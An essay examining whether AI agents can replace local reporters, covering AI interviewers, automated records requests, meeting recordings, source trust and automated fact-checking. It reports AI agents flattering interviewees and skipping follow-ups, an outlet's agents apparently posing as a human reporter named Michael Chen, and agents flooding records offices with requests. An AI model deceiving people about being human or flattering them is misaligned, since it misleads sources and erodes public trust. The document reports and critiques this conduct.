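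Better interview design can help. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes a model that reads a person's answers to ten open questions, then asks three to five more that quote the person's own words and focus on anything unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic of the person. A newsroom could use the same method for a written interview with a council member. If the model could also search years of meeting transcripts, it might catch contradictions that a tired reporter would miss.

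### Hoover's voice agent

Amanda Hoover, a reporter at Business Insider, built an AI agent in 2026 to do her job. She used ElevenLabs software to make a voice agent, which can hold a spoken conversation, and sent it into live virtual interviews, according to *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026). She told her subjects what it was and why she was using it.

The agent, which spoke in a cloned voice, flattered the people it interviewed and skipped follow-up questions. AI Foundation's *I Built an Agent to Do My Job* (2026) reports that the agent's conversation was too stilted for real interviews. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender advised Hoover, said "the agreeableness seemed more fake than the actual fake voice." According to the headline on Hoover's article, the agent also hung up on her boss.

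An interviewer's flattery can sometimes help, because a resident who has never spoken to a journalist may say more to someone warm. But if a council member gives a vague answer and the agent praises it and moves on, the council member has no reason to be more specific.

The model in the 2024 study asked too many follow-ups, but the study counted remarks such as "Can you tell us more?", which don't challenge the interviewee. Its finding is therefore consistent with an agent skipping follow-ups that would. Hoover's experiment was also a single trial with one agent. A developer can tell an agent not to praise answers and to repeat any question the subject hasn't answered, and newer models will probably follow such instructions better.

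The experiment is weaker evidence about whether officials would agree to be interviewed. Pachal points out that Hoover's subjects agreed to talk because they knew her and because the interview was an experiment about AI. Neither reason applies to a town manager who has to defend a failed contract.

### Why a job applicant talks to AI

AI interviewers already do well in other fields. The best evidence comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a study of about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

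In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received a job offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, although the firm's recruiters had expected the agent to do worse. The AI group was also more likely to start work and still be there a month later. The agent covered more topics on average, and its interviews brought out more of the information recruiters use. Applicants found the conversation less natural but rated the interview about as highly overall. Among those who had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

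Only 5% of applicants in the AI group ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Officials may refuse often enough to make access a problem, because they have less reason to answer than applicants, who usually improve their chances of getting the job by answering fully. An official who fully answers questions about a failed contract may lose votes, and he may lose nothing by staying silent.

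Hiring interviews also differ from a reporter's interviews. Recruiters and the AI agent followed the same guide but could adapt their follow-up questions. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that AI's greater consistency gives it an advantage when a firm repeats an interview many times and would otherwise divide the work among many people. A reporter may interview a mayor about a land deal only once, and the best question may come from something the mayor just said.

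Some local reporting does look more like recruitment. For a story like the Connecticut Mirror's on school bus cameras, a voice agent could call every town clerk in the state and ask whether the town had a contract, what it cost and when it expired. Clerks have little reason to hide these facts, but some would still hang up.

Debt collection is closer to a difficult interview, because the person who answers the phone often doesn't want to talk. Jabarian and Henkel cite research in which AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by phone. They also cite a study in which AI changed people's beliefs in conspiracy theories, so the agents' trouble with debtors doesn't mean models are bad at persuasion in general.

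Voice agents may also miss cues that a reporter would hear. Jabarian and Henkel's agent converted the applicant's speech to text, used a language model to write a reply, then turned the reply into speech. An agent that works this way will tend to lose long pauses and sarcastic tones in the transcript. These cues matter little when an applicant lists her previous jobs, but a reporter can use them to decide which of a mayor's answers to follow up on.

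People also seem to like written AI interviews. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, used its Anthropic Interviewer to question 1,250 people about AI at work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher out of 7. Anthropic recruited them through platforms where people sign up for small online jobs, and it warns that they may have been more positive than workers in general. They had also all agreed to take part. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of a political interview, since a mayor who enjoyed one probably wasn't asked hard questions.

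### Emails that nobody answers

When Pachal, who writes a newsletter about AI and the media, advertised for a freelance writer in 2026, AI agents applied. One, called Winnie, offered to interview people for case studies. It later sent Pachal a status report listing 113 emails to 63 organisations, one reply (from Pachal) and no interviews.

These figures come from the agent's own report, so they may not be exact. They also lack a human comparison, which matters because organisations ignore plenty of emails from freelancers they have never heard of. Leaving out Pachal, Winnie heard from none of 62 organisations. If 2% of organisations normally answered such requests, the chance of hearing from none would be better than one in four. If 10% did, it would be about one in 700. Winnie's reply rate was clearly poor, but an unknown person sending the same emails might have done almost as badly.

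Pachal thinks recipients ignore agents because the person behind the agent didn't consider the request worth their own time. This probably applies to officials too, but a city press officer's job includes answering questions from the public, which isn't true of most people at the organisations Winnie contacted. A newspaper could measure the difference by sending the same factual question to several hundred city press offices, half from a named reporter and half from an agent that disclosed it was an agent and named the paper using it.

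Other editors are also receiving messages from agents. In October 2026, Kate Knibbs wrote in Wired about Jayden, Sam and Zack, which MATR's *AI Agents Trying to Be Real-Life Journalists* (2026) describes as AI agents pitching reported stories and investigative features. Pachal writes that Knibbs traced three of the agents she profiled to a single human creator and found that editors were receiving large numbers of AI pitches every day. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes a similar influx of AI-written pitches at science publications.

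A flood of automated requests could also make it harder for human reporters to reach officials. Sending another hundred interview requests costs an agent's owner almost nothing, but someone at city hall has to open them. If officials respond by filtering out unfamiliar senders, they could miss a new reporter's first email. They also can't easily tell whether messages from three agents come from three outlets or from one person.

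Some people answer agents. An applicant called Ash told Pachal at the start of its message that it was an AI, and he accepted its offer of a sample article because his newsroom exists partly to test AI. The draft arrived within a day, and he thought it might be publishable after editing and a full fact-check. Officials sometimes have their own reasons to reply. A mayor who wants publicity for a new library might answer anyone who asks about it, but may ignore an agent that asks why the library cost twice as much as planned.

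### Disclosing the agent or hiding it

Anyone who sends an AI agent to question officials has to decide whether to disclose that it is AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona found that people lost trust in someone who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the AI's work.

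Ober's examples involve people using AI in their own work, such as grading or design, so they don't show how many officials would refuse an interview with an AI. Nearly all of Jabarian and Henkel's applicants kept talking after the agent identified itself. Disclosure may do little to deter an official who wants coverage. But it gives an official who would rather not answer a good excuse, because refusing to talk to a bot sounds more reasonable to most voters than refusing to talk to the local paper.

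Hiding the agent avoids that excuse, and at least one outlet seems to have tried it. The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared in December 2025, published 94 articles in less than four months with no bylines or named editors. Johnston began the investigation behind *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* after Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from an Acutus reporter called Michael Chen. Chen asked for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written question-and-answer interview.

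Johnston found no public trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus. The site's code referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent," and included a place for an editor to suggest questions. Johnston says his account of how the site worked is a best guess based on this code, but the evidence that Chen was an AI agent is strong.

Many of the site's quotations seem to have come from material already on the web, but at least one person appears to have answered the agent. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share my thoughts" with Acutus, which he took to be the work of independent journalists. Acutus quoted him in an article about hiring people for their skills.

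Fuller's answers suggest that concealment can work with an expert who is happy to discuss his subject, but they are little guide to how guarded officials would respond. Calvin, whose organisation had more reason to be careful, passed the email to Johnston, and the site was soon exposed. As of August 2026, it had published nothing new since the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

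The deception also kept Fuller from judging whom he was helping. Johnston linked Acutus to a Republican public relations firm, and less directly to a political group funded mainly by OpenAI's president and one of the company's investors. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and both the company and the political group have distanced themselves from the site. Whoever was behind the site, a professor who thinks he is talking to an independent reporter hasn't agreed to supply quotations for anonymous operators and their software.

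A local outlet also has practical reasons to disclose its use of AI. In the Arizona experiments, trust fell furthest when someone else exposed it. A website that needs only one quotation from each expert may be able to accept that risk. A beat depends on asking the same clerk, police chief and council members for information year after year, so an outlet that deceived them could lose most of its sources in a week.

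Agents can also mishandle what people tell them in confidence. An Acutus article reported that one organisation had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with a man the site was criticising. Johnston questions whether the agent followed the rules on what a reporter may publish. A confidential source who could lose their job would have even more reason to worry about what an agent might publish.

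### Making refusal costly

Software can publish a refusal to comment as easily as an answer. The same Acutus article criticised John Sherman, a journalist who campaigns on AI safety, for a remark about people burning down data centers. It said the site had asked each client of Sherman's consulting firm whether they would keep working with him, and that none had agreed to comment. It also named an adviser to his nonprofit who, it said, had ignored repeated requests and "did not denounce the calls for violence."

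This is like a nasty version of what reporters do when an official won't answer. It works only if the official cares who reads it. Johnston found just four links to Acutus on Twitter. A mayor can safely ignore an outlet like that, and her voters may not blame her for not answering an agent that has also emailed a hundred other people.

If a mayor ignores a question about a contract, a reporter can press for an answer by asking again in front of residents as the mayor leaves a meeting. She can also call the council member who voted against the contract and is eager to explain why. An AI agent can send another email, but the mayor's office can block it.

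Officials would have a reason to answer an agent's written questions if an established newspaper that most voters read sent them and printed the refusals under an editor's name. The editor would then have to defend the questions and deal with complaints, so the newsroom would still need someone who knew the beat.

### Records requests

Public records laws make officials' consent much less of a problem, because they bind an agency even if its staff dislike the person asking. If the agency refuses a request, the requester can often appeal. A language model can draft a request in seconds, and an agent can submit it through an online portal.

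AI agents have begun submitting public records requests. In WHRO's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (November 2026), a department spokesperson described "an influx in nonsensical or incomplete communication requests" over several months, some of them through its records portal. An agency's legal duty to respond is little help to a requester whose agent can't specify which document to provide.

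Much of the growth in requests comes from companies that sell data. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), startups collect records from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn the records into sales leads. Two of these companies each send about 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. Even if it sent them only on weekdays, that would be 2.6 million a year, well above the record 1.7 million that all federal agencies received in their last fiscal year.

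AI also makes it easier for individuals to make requests. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI wrote all or part of at least 29% of the requests that the federal Department of Education received in July 2026. There were almost no such requests before 2025.

Small offices have trouble keeping up. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, one clerk handled records requests along with the budget, vendor payments and tax disputes. Ann Arbor received 937 requests last year, up from 581 in 2021. The Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reported that Chautauqua County, New York, blamed AI for its growing load and that its law department asked for an extra paralegal at a cost of $105,982. A newsroom that files hundreds of automated requests can therefore delay answers for everyone, including itself.

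Delays can already make a public records request useless for daily news. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Its author, Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, writes that many reporters have given up on the federal law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. State laws set different deadlines, but a reporter who needs an answer before a vote that week will usually do better by calling someone.

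Marshall sees little risk in agencies using AI for routine tasks, such as acknowledging a request or estimating when a response will be ready. An outlet's AI agent could correspond with an agency's AI system for weeks before a person reads anything. That would be fine for a request to see a contract, but it wouldn't help a reporter find out why the council signed it.

Governments are also making rules about who can ask. California has enacted a law declaring that AI systems aren't members of the public. An agent there presumably can't claim the public's right to records in its own name, although an editor could still sign a request that AI drafted. Some agencies have added captchas to their request portals to keep out automated programs. Even without such rules, a press officer can choose not to reply to an agent.

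Other measures could affect human reporters too. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of their costs from commercial requesters. She suggests that agencies post commonly requested information before anyone asks, which would help both reporters and AI outlets. Adams County, Indiana, has banned commercial use of its records, and state law lets agencies charge people from other states, serve residents first and deny requests that look like data scraping. Someone in California who runs an AI outlet for an Indiana town could pay more and wait longer for a document than a reporter who lives in the town.

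## What is never recorded, and the sources who reveal it

A records request can only produce records that exist. Many American councils and boards still meet without a camera. Even when there is a camera, it doesn't capture the closed session, the phone calls before the vote or the conversation in the corridor afterwards. An AI agent can learn about these only if someone tells it or later writes them down.

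### Meetings that nobody films

*LocalView, a database of public meetings for the study of local politics* (Barari and Simko, 2023) is the closest thing to a national count of local governments that post meeting videos. Barari and Simko searched YouTube for every incorporated place in the country and found videos from 2,861 governments, about 3% of the nearly 100,000 local governments in the United States. The true share must be higher, because the search missed governments that post their videos elsewhere, and the data end in 2022. The places they found were fairly large, with a median population of 13,870, compared with roughly 1,000 for American localities in general.

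*Michigan local leaders report alarming declines in resident engagement* (Fitzpatrick, Horner and Leiser, 2025) found that 23% of Michigan's local governments streamed or broadcast their main meetings, up from 15% in 2012. About two-thirds of counties and 57% of cities did so, but only 17% of villages and 12% of townships. Townships pull the average down because they make up most of the state's local governments, so the share of residents whose government streams its meetings is probably well above 23%.

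Almost every municipality in New York streamed its meetings at the height of the pandemic, but most then stopped. Only 285 of the 1,240 municipalities counted outside New York City, or 23%, still streamed or recorded their meetings. The Altamont Enterprise's *Local governments should be required to livestream meetings, says report* puts the share at 13% for towns and villages with fewer than 5,000 people and 38% for larger ones. In rural Otsego County, four of the 34 municipalities posted video in 2023 and six had no website, according to AllOtsego.

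These figures weaken the "better than nothing" argument for AI outlets, because that argument is mostly about small towns, which are the least likely to have a recording for software to transcribe. Written minutes may also be late. A study publicised by the New York State Senate (2021) found that 70% of local governments failed to post theirs on time.

This part of the problem is cheap to fix, though. Rensselaerville, a small rural town in New York, streams its board meetings with an iPad and an inexpensive microphone. In nearby Knox, a resident streamed meetings from her phone. Rhode Island PBS's *Rhode Island ACLU Calls for Improvements to Remote Municipal Meetings* reported that 33 of the state's 39 city and town councils offered livestreams, as did 30 of its 34 school committees.

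A recording can also be unusable. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study of who speaks at council meetings, had to drop Oakland, California, because the recordings were too short or corrupted to tell the speakers apart. Across all its cities, it lost 51 of 1,618 recordings, about 3%, to problems like these. Researchers can tolerate that loss, but a newsroom that relies on recordings could miss an important meeting.

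### What the new access laws require

Since July 2025, Indiana has required city and town councils, county and township boards, and elected school boards to stream their meetings. They must keep each recording online for at least 90 days, according to FBT Gibbons' *Indiana Political Subdivisions Required to Livestream, Record, and Archive All Public Meetings*. An outlet that wants to compare this year's budget debate with last year's therefore has to save its own copies.

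Indiana's live-streaming law doesn't explicitly cover plan commissions, where many rezonings start. According to The B Square's *Live-streamed govt meetings now required by Indiana law*, a commission has to stream only if it routinely meets in the same room as a body the law does cover. The state's records agency also advises officials to remove AI note-taking bots from remote meetings, but software can still transcribe the public stream.

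California's recent change, Senate Bill 707, mainly expands public participation. From July 2026 until January 2030, larger public bodies must let residents attend and comment by phone or two-way video. According to the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1187 (Durazo)* (2026), the requirement covers councils and county boards in places with at least 30,000 people, smaller cities in the most populous counties, and some large special districts. It reverses a common move away from remote comment. Of the 96 California cities in Martin and Venugopal's sample that had ever offered live remote comment, 61 had gone back to in-person comment only, and all of them are large enough for the law to cover.

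The law adds less to the record than it might seem to. An earlier draft would have required any council or county board that had ever streamed video to keep doing so, but the final version doesn't require broadcasting, according to the California State Association of Counties' *SB 707 (Durazo)* (2025). A council could comply by offering a phone line and leave no video. Software could transcribe the call live, although a person might have to join on its behalf now that California has declared that AI systems aren't members of the public. The remote-access requirement doesn't cover advisory bodies, subcommittees or school districts, according to AALRR's *SB 707 Expands and Modernizes Open Meeting and Teleconferencing Requirements*.

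A second bill, signed in September 2026, removed the law's requirements to translate agendas and run an electronic system for document requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 1187* (2026). The remote access rules stayed in force.

### Closed sessions and private conversations

Stroka, in *Behind closed doors*, added up how long four public boards in Weston County, Wyoming, spent in closed session in 2025. The school board spent almost exactly half its meeting time there, the hospital board 34%, the county commissioners 7% and the Newcastle city council 6%. Together they spent 51 of their 241 meeting hours in closed session, or about a fifth.

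Stroka added up the school board's time in closed session from the minutes, which list each session's length and the legal reason for it. Software could do the same for every board in the state. But the minutes don't record what the board discussed during those 24 hours.

Much of this secrecy is proper. A hospital board shouldn't discuss patients in public, and the school board's chair said one legal matter could take 20 or more sessions. But officials have some choice about how much they close. Newcastle's council cut its share of closed business by more than half in a year after a new mayor promised to do more in the open. Across 14 cities in the Salt Lake Valley, the share of council meetings that were partly closed in 2016 ranged from 4% to 73% (The Salt Lake Tribune, *73% of Draper's City Council meetings were closed to the public*, 2017). Draper, which had the highest share, attributed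 its closures to lawsuits and land purchases that came with growth.

Boards sometimes break the rules for closing a meeting. WBFO's *Behind closed doors* (2021) reported on a review of 158 motions by New York school boards to go into closed session. The review found that 61% didn't comply with the state's open meetings law. A common fault was giving "personnel" as the reason without saying whether the board was hiring or disciplining someone. A language model could check every such motion in the state, which no newspaper has the staff to do. It would find the badly worded motions, but a board with something to hide can word its motion correctly.

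North Carolina boards have to keep an account of their closed sessions and, with some exceptions, release it on request. CBS News reported that when ten newsrooms asked for these accounts, boards often released them slowly, if at all, and many were heavily redacted.

Other conversations leave no minutes. Only about 1% of the council votes in Martin and Venugopal's study failed, and the high share of unanimous votes barely fell when they counted each consent calendar as a single vote. Some of the persuading probably happens earlier, in private, though members may also agree about most things, or staff may hold back proposals that they expect to lose. Open meetings laws generally apply once a majority of members discuss public business, so two members of a five-member council can usually discuss it legally in private.

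When officials discuss a plan over lunch before voting on it, the transcript of the vote may contain only the count. If one of them opposed the plan in March and supported it in June, a reporter has to ask her why, or ask a colleague who was at the lunch.

### Where reporters get their stories

Zvi Reich, an Israeli journalism researcher, has spent much of his career measuring where news comes from. He interviews reporters, asking them to reconstruct, story by story, how they obtained what they recently published. His paper *The process model of news initiative* (2006) reports that sources usually contacted the reporter first, with something new. Once reporters were gathering further information, they started about 70% of the contacts.

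An AI agent is better suited to the second stage, where it can send as many questions as its owner likes, than to the first, where someone has to decide to contact it. Many first contacts are presumably announcements from press officers, who would gladly send them to an agent too. But an employee who is worried about her boss has to think harder about whom to tell.

Reich's *The impact of technology on news reporting* found that the telephone remained the main reporting tool at three leading national newspapers in Israel across a decade, while the internet and social media were marginal as news sources. A later study covering 15 years, *The decline in orally negotiated news*, found that the telephone was losing its dominance and face-to-face contact was also declining, while email was among the channels growing in use. Coddington and Molyneux's *Making sources visible* describes a related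 shift towards published sources. Human reporters have therefore been moving towards the material that software handles best, and a reporter who works mainly from emails and documents does less that an AI agent couldn't do.

The 15-year study also explains what they may be giving up. It compares channels by how much a reporter can learn through them, how easily she can challenge what she hears, and whether she can use the same channel to verify it. New technology tends to do better when it bypasses people, as a searchable database does, while phone calls and face-to-face meetings do better when the information comes from a person. For example, a city manager can have a lawyer edit an emailed answer, but a reporter in his office can interrupt him and ask to see an invoice.

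A small share of stories could still matter a great deal. If only ten of the 200 stories a reporter publishes in a year start with a face-to-face conversation, those ten could include the one that leads to an audit. Reich's figures for contacts and channels don't measure this importance, because they count a road closure and a bribery case as one item each. They also come from national newspapers in a small country, where reporting may be quite different from that of a weekly in Ohio.

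A researcher could test the idea by taking local stories that led to a resignation, an audit or a policy change, and comparing their origins with those of ordinary stories from the same newsrooms. The comparison would need care, because reporters may choose to meet people in person when they already know a story is important.

### How a source comes to trust a reporter

Suppose a payroll clerk processes overtime for a town's police department, and a reporter calls her every few months to check a figure. His stories are usually accurate, and the paper corrects the ones that are wrong. One day the clerk mentions that the chief is about to retire and asks the reporter not to publish it yet, and he doesn't. When she notices two years later that an officer is claiming more hours than there are in a week, she has some evidence of what the reporter will do if she tells him.

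She also knows where to find him. If he breaks a promise not to name her, she can complain to his editor and tell everyone at town hall, and she may be able to sue. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a campaign for governor of Minnesota, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to identify him. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the newspapers from his claim, and he eventually won $200,000.

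An agent could supply the regular contact, perhaps better than a person. Reporters at small papers often leave after a year or two, while an agent could keep answering the clerk's messages and remember all of them. It could also build a record of fair treatment if its articles were consistently accurate. The clerk can judge that by reading what it publishes about people she knows.

An agent can promise not to name the clerk, but that promise is harder to trust because the agent has no job or reputation to lose if it breaks it. Its publisher has both, so a promise from a named publisher could be worth something. If the outlet is anonymous, the clerk has nobody to hold responsible. The risk isn't new, since in Cohen's case people promised not to name him and others in the same newsrooms broke that promise.

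Most American states have shield laws, which limit when a court can force journalists to identify a confidential source. These laws vary in whom they cover, but they were written for people who gather news. An editor who runs an AI agent could probably claim protection in many states. It's less clear whether that protection would apply if a source had spoken only to software and a technology company owned the records of the conversation.

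An AI agent's records of its conversations can put sources at risk. A reporter can leave her phone in the car, take no notes and keep a source's name in her head, but a conversation with an agent exists as text or audio on a computer. Another company often owns that computer, and a lawyer can subpoena the company for the conversation. Deleting a chat may not remove the record. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against the company. The order stayed in force for several months.

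A newsroom can reduce this risk by running an open model on its own computer and deleting each conversation, but the clerk couldn't check that it had done so. Human reporters' records aren't always safe either. In 2023, police in Marion, Kansas, raided the local newspaper and took its computers and phones.

Some sources might still prefer to talk to a machine. In a small town, the reporter may be the police chief's neighbour, and someone could see a source having coffee with the reporter. Many newsrooms already have encrypted systems that let people send documents anonymously. An AI agent could help a nervous source decide which documents to send, as long as the newsroom could keep that conversation as secure as the documents.

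### The Bell salaries, step by step

In 2010 two Los Angeles Times reporters, Jeff Gottlieb and Ruben Vives, were reporting on Maywood, a small city in Los Angeles County that planned to lay off its employees and have neighbouring Bell run its services. While asking about Maywood, they learned that the district attorney's office was looking into how much Bell paid its part-time council members. They requested the pay records at Bell's city hall. The city manager, Robert Rizzo, eventually met them at a local park with several other officials. The reporters got the contracts and asked him what he earned.

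On July 15 the paper reported that Rizzo's salary was $787,637 a year. Bell had fewer than 40,000 residents, many of them poor. The police chief earned $457,000, and most council members earned close to $100,000. Rizzo, his assistant and the police chief soon resigned. Rizzo later went to prison, and the Times won a Pulitzer Prize.

The table marks what a current model could do if the same story came up today.

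| Step | Could a model do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice Maywood's plan to hire Bell | Alone | The plan was public |
| Learn of the inquiry into council pay | Not at all | It came up in a conversation about another city |
| Work out which records to request | Alone, given the tip | Pay records and contracts are standard documents |
| Get the city to release them | With a person's help | The city may stall until someone threatens to sue |
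| Question Rizzo about his pay | Not at all | He met the reporters in person, with colleagues present |
| Add up the pay in the contracts | Alone | This is reading and arithmetic |
| Compare it with pay in other cities | Alone | California now publishes the figures |
| Check the story and publish it | With a person's help | Someone has to answer for accusations this serious |
| Follow up what residents and staff say next | With a person's help | Software can sort the tips, but many callers will want a person |

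A model could therefore do much of the work with documents. However, the story depended on the second step, which would have been hard for an agent. It could have phoned the district attorney's office to ask about Maywood, but a prosecutor would have had little reason to tell a piece of software about an unannounced inquiry in another city.

Getting the records can also require a lawsuit. Scicchitano and Kelety report in *Locked out of local government* that weakened local news organisations have little money for one. In California, a requester who sues and wins can recover legal fees from the agency. A city will take the threat of such a suit more seriously from a large newspaper with lawyers than from an AI agent that requests records by email.

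A Bell resident had already asked for the figures, and in 2008 the city gave him a document that put Rizzo's pay at about $15,500 a month, far below the real amount. An AI agent that made the same request could have received the same false document, and software that checks facts against official records would have accepted it. The Times reporters had reason to be suspicious because they knew prosecutors were interested.

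Bell is weaker evidence for the value of long relationships. The first story depended on people being willing to tell a reporter something she hadn't known to ask about, which can happen on a first call. It didn't require an insider at city hall who had come to trust her over several years.

Software would also be more likely to find a similar salary now, because California's state controller began publishing pay for local government jobs after the scandal. An agent could rank every city manager in the state by pay and compare the list with each city's population. Rizzo would have been near the top if Bell had reported his pay honestly.

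### Scandals that no source would mention

Defenders of AI monitoring can add that sources have their own interests, and that many people who know about wrongdoing are taking part in it or are afraid to speak. A reporter who waits for a tip may never get one, but an agent that reads every contract, payroll file and set of minutes doesn't depend on an insider coming forward.

A case from Atlanta, which predates generative AI, suggests that analysing data can help expose hidden wrongdoing. In 2008 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution analysed state test results and found schools where scores had risen by improbable amounts. The state later examined the answer sheets for erasures. In 2011 its investigators reported cheating at 44 Atlanta schools and named 178 educators. They also described a culture of fear and retaliation in the district, which helps explain why relying on teachers to come forward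 hadn't worked.

The newspaper needed specialist skills to do that analysis. An agent could now run a similar one every year for every school district that publishes its scores, and could also search documents that older statistical methods couldn't handle. Even if nobody suspected anything, it might find that three companies bidding for a road contract share an address, or that a council keeps splitting purchases into parts just small enough to avoid competitive bidding.

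Most of the oddities AI found in test scores would have innocent explanations. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 130 false alarms. Scores can jump because a school got a new principal or different children moved into the area. An outlet that published every alarm would accuse a lot of honest teachers, so someone has to find out what happened at each school.

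In Atlanta, the scores showed investigators which schools to look at, but the investigators had to interview people who worked there to learn who had changed the answers and why they had been afraid to refuse. More than 80 of the educators confessed to the investigators, who had the legal power to make them respond to questions.

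## Checking whether a statement is true

Before investigators exposed the cheating in Atlanta's schools, a reporter could have copied the test scores accurately and still misled readers about how much the children had learned. An editor checking a story has to ask whether it matches its source and whether the source is correct.

Suppose a public works director tells a town council that crews have repaired the bridge on Mill Road, and software reports this under the headline "Crews repair Mill Road bridge." An editor who plays the recording will hear the director say so, and the article passes the first check. But drivers may still find the bridge closed. The director may have repeated what a contractor told her, or she may have meant a temporary patch. She could also be lying, though honest mistakes are probably more common.

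Attributing a claim to its source helps only a little. Reporters every day write sentences like "The director said that crews had repaired the bridge", which is true if the director said it, whatever condition the bridge is in. A driver who reads that sentence will still take Mill Road, believing that the bridge has been repaired.

Software can do much of the first check because it has both the article and the recording, although a transcription error can make a wrong sentence look right. For the second check, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the director. Sometimes a document is enough. An engineer's inspection report would be good evidence that the work took place, and an agent could request one. If the question is only whether the council voted to pay for the bridge, the signed ordinance settles it. But records can be wrong. A contractor can send an invoice before finishing the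 work, and the city of Bell gave a resident an official document with a false figure for its manager's pay.

### What Redazione Zero's agents compare

Redazione Zero, the Italian AI outlet published by software developer Emilio Salmeri, covers general news and leaves all checking before publication to software. According to Kahn, two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news separately every morning, and automated checks filter what they find. The system follows a public charter to choose and write the stories. Separate agents then fact-check each article and can block it. A last agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

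Kahn doesn't describe any step where an agent phones someone or goes anywhere, so the checking agents presumably compare an article with other text, such as the reports gathered that morning and whatever else they can find online. This can still catch many errors. If three newspapers put the cost of a bridge at €2 million and the draft has €20 million, an agent can stop the draft. But if all three newspapers copied a wrong figure from the same press release, comparing the draft with them won't reveal the error.

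Suppose officials are wrong one time in 20 when they say a bridge has been repaired. Ten articles that quote the same official will still be wrong one time in 20. But if an engineer inspects the bridge independently and is also wrong one time in 20, both will be wrong only one time in 400. Software that counts matching articles can easily count ten repetitions of one official's claim as independent checks. Using models from two companies makes it less likely that both will misread a report in the same way, but it doesn't help if the report itself is false.

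*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Redazione Zero has published four corrections, one involving a misinterpreted fact-check. Fact-checks are generally hard for software to interpret because they repeat a false claim in order to reject it, and a program looking for text that supports the claim can mistake the repetition for support.

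An outlet can only correct the errors that somebody notices, so the small count of four may leave some out. Readers of Redazione Zero can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and they can compare its national stories with many other outlets' versions. But a resident reading the only account of a sewer board meeting has nothing to compare it with.

The charter keeps the system away from some subjects where mistakes do the most harm. It bans crime and court reporting, medical advice, information about doses, and any detail that would identify a child. This is sensible because nobody supervises the software story by story, and a wrong name in a crime report can ruin an innocent person's life.

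Local government would be hard to cover under the same rules, because councils pay to settle lawsuits and prosecutors sometimes charge officials. An outlet with this charter could have reported the salaries in Bell, but it would have had to stop when Rizzo's case reached court.

Another Italian company, ProofPress, makes a stronger claim for automated checking. Its 12 agents monitor about 4,000 sources, and it certifies what it publishes. Its founder told Il Sole 24 Ore that this "makes the news true, transparent and fake-proof." A certificate could help show where an article came from and whether anyone had altered it, but it can't make the article true. If the director was mistaken about the Mill Road bridge, a certified article repeating the mistake would still be wrong.

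### Tucson Daily Brief

Nicholas De Leon, a Consumer Reports reporter, runs Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time. The site costs him less than $40 a month, according to TWiT's *How Nicholas de Leon Is Using AI to Build a Local Newsroom*. It is a useful case because he checks some kinds of story more thoroughly than others.

De Leon's software transcribes the streamed audio of council meetings and drafts a report. According to Abu-Fadel, De Leon considers these drafts about 90% ready to publish. He compares each draft with the transcript, then edits and approves it. This comparison covers the first check well, except for transcription errors.

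One of these reports, De Leon's *Tucson approves a new Costco on the southeast side* (2026), covers the city council's 7-0 vote on November 17 to approve the store. According to the report, the council member who made the motion said the store was expected to create about 320 jobs and add about $47.3 million a year to the local economy. A reader could confirm against the video that she gave these forecasts, but this first check would not show whether they are accurate.

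The figures may still be poor forecasts. They imply about $148,000 per job, far more than most warehouse store workers earn, so the dollar figure presumably includes other things, such as sales or spending by suppliers. A reporter would want to know who produced it, and whether the 320 jobs include any that would move from other shops in Tucson. Software could raise these questions as easily as a person could, but somebody would then have to get the answers. Nobody will know how many people the store employs until it opens.

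De Leon did more for another Costco story. People in Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson, wanted to know whether they were getting one. He used AI to help write the article but made the calls himself, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026). The show's host is an AI journalist that works under human editors, and the show's account draws partly on emails with De Leon.

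For *Oro Valley Confirms Ongoing Contact With Costco* (2026), De Leon questioned the town, the company that owns a likely site and Costco. The town answered two rounds of written questions. Its spokesman wrote that the town had first approached Costco about four and a half years earlier, had tried again two years earlier and was still in contact. Asked whether Costco was interested in a location there, the town said it had nothing definitive to report. The landowner was open to a large store, and Costco declined to comment.

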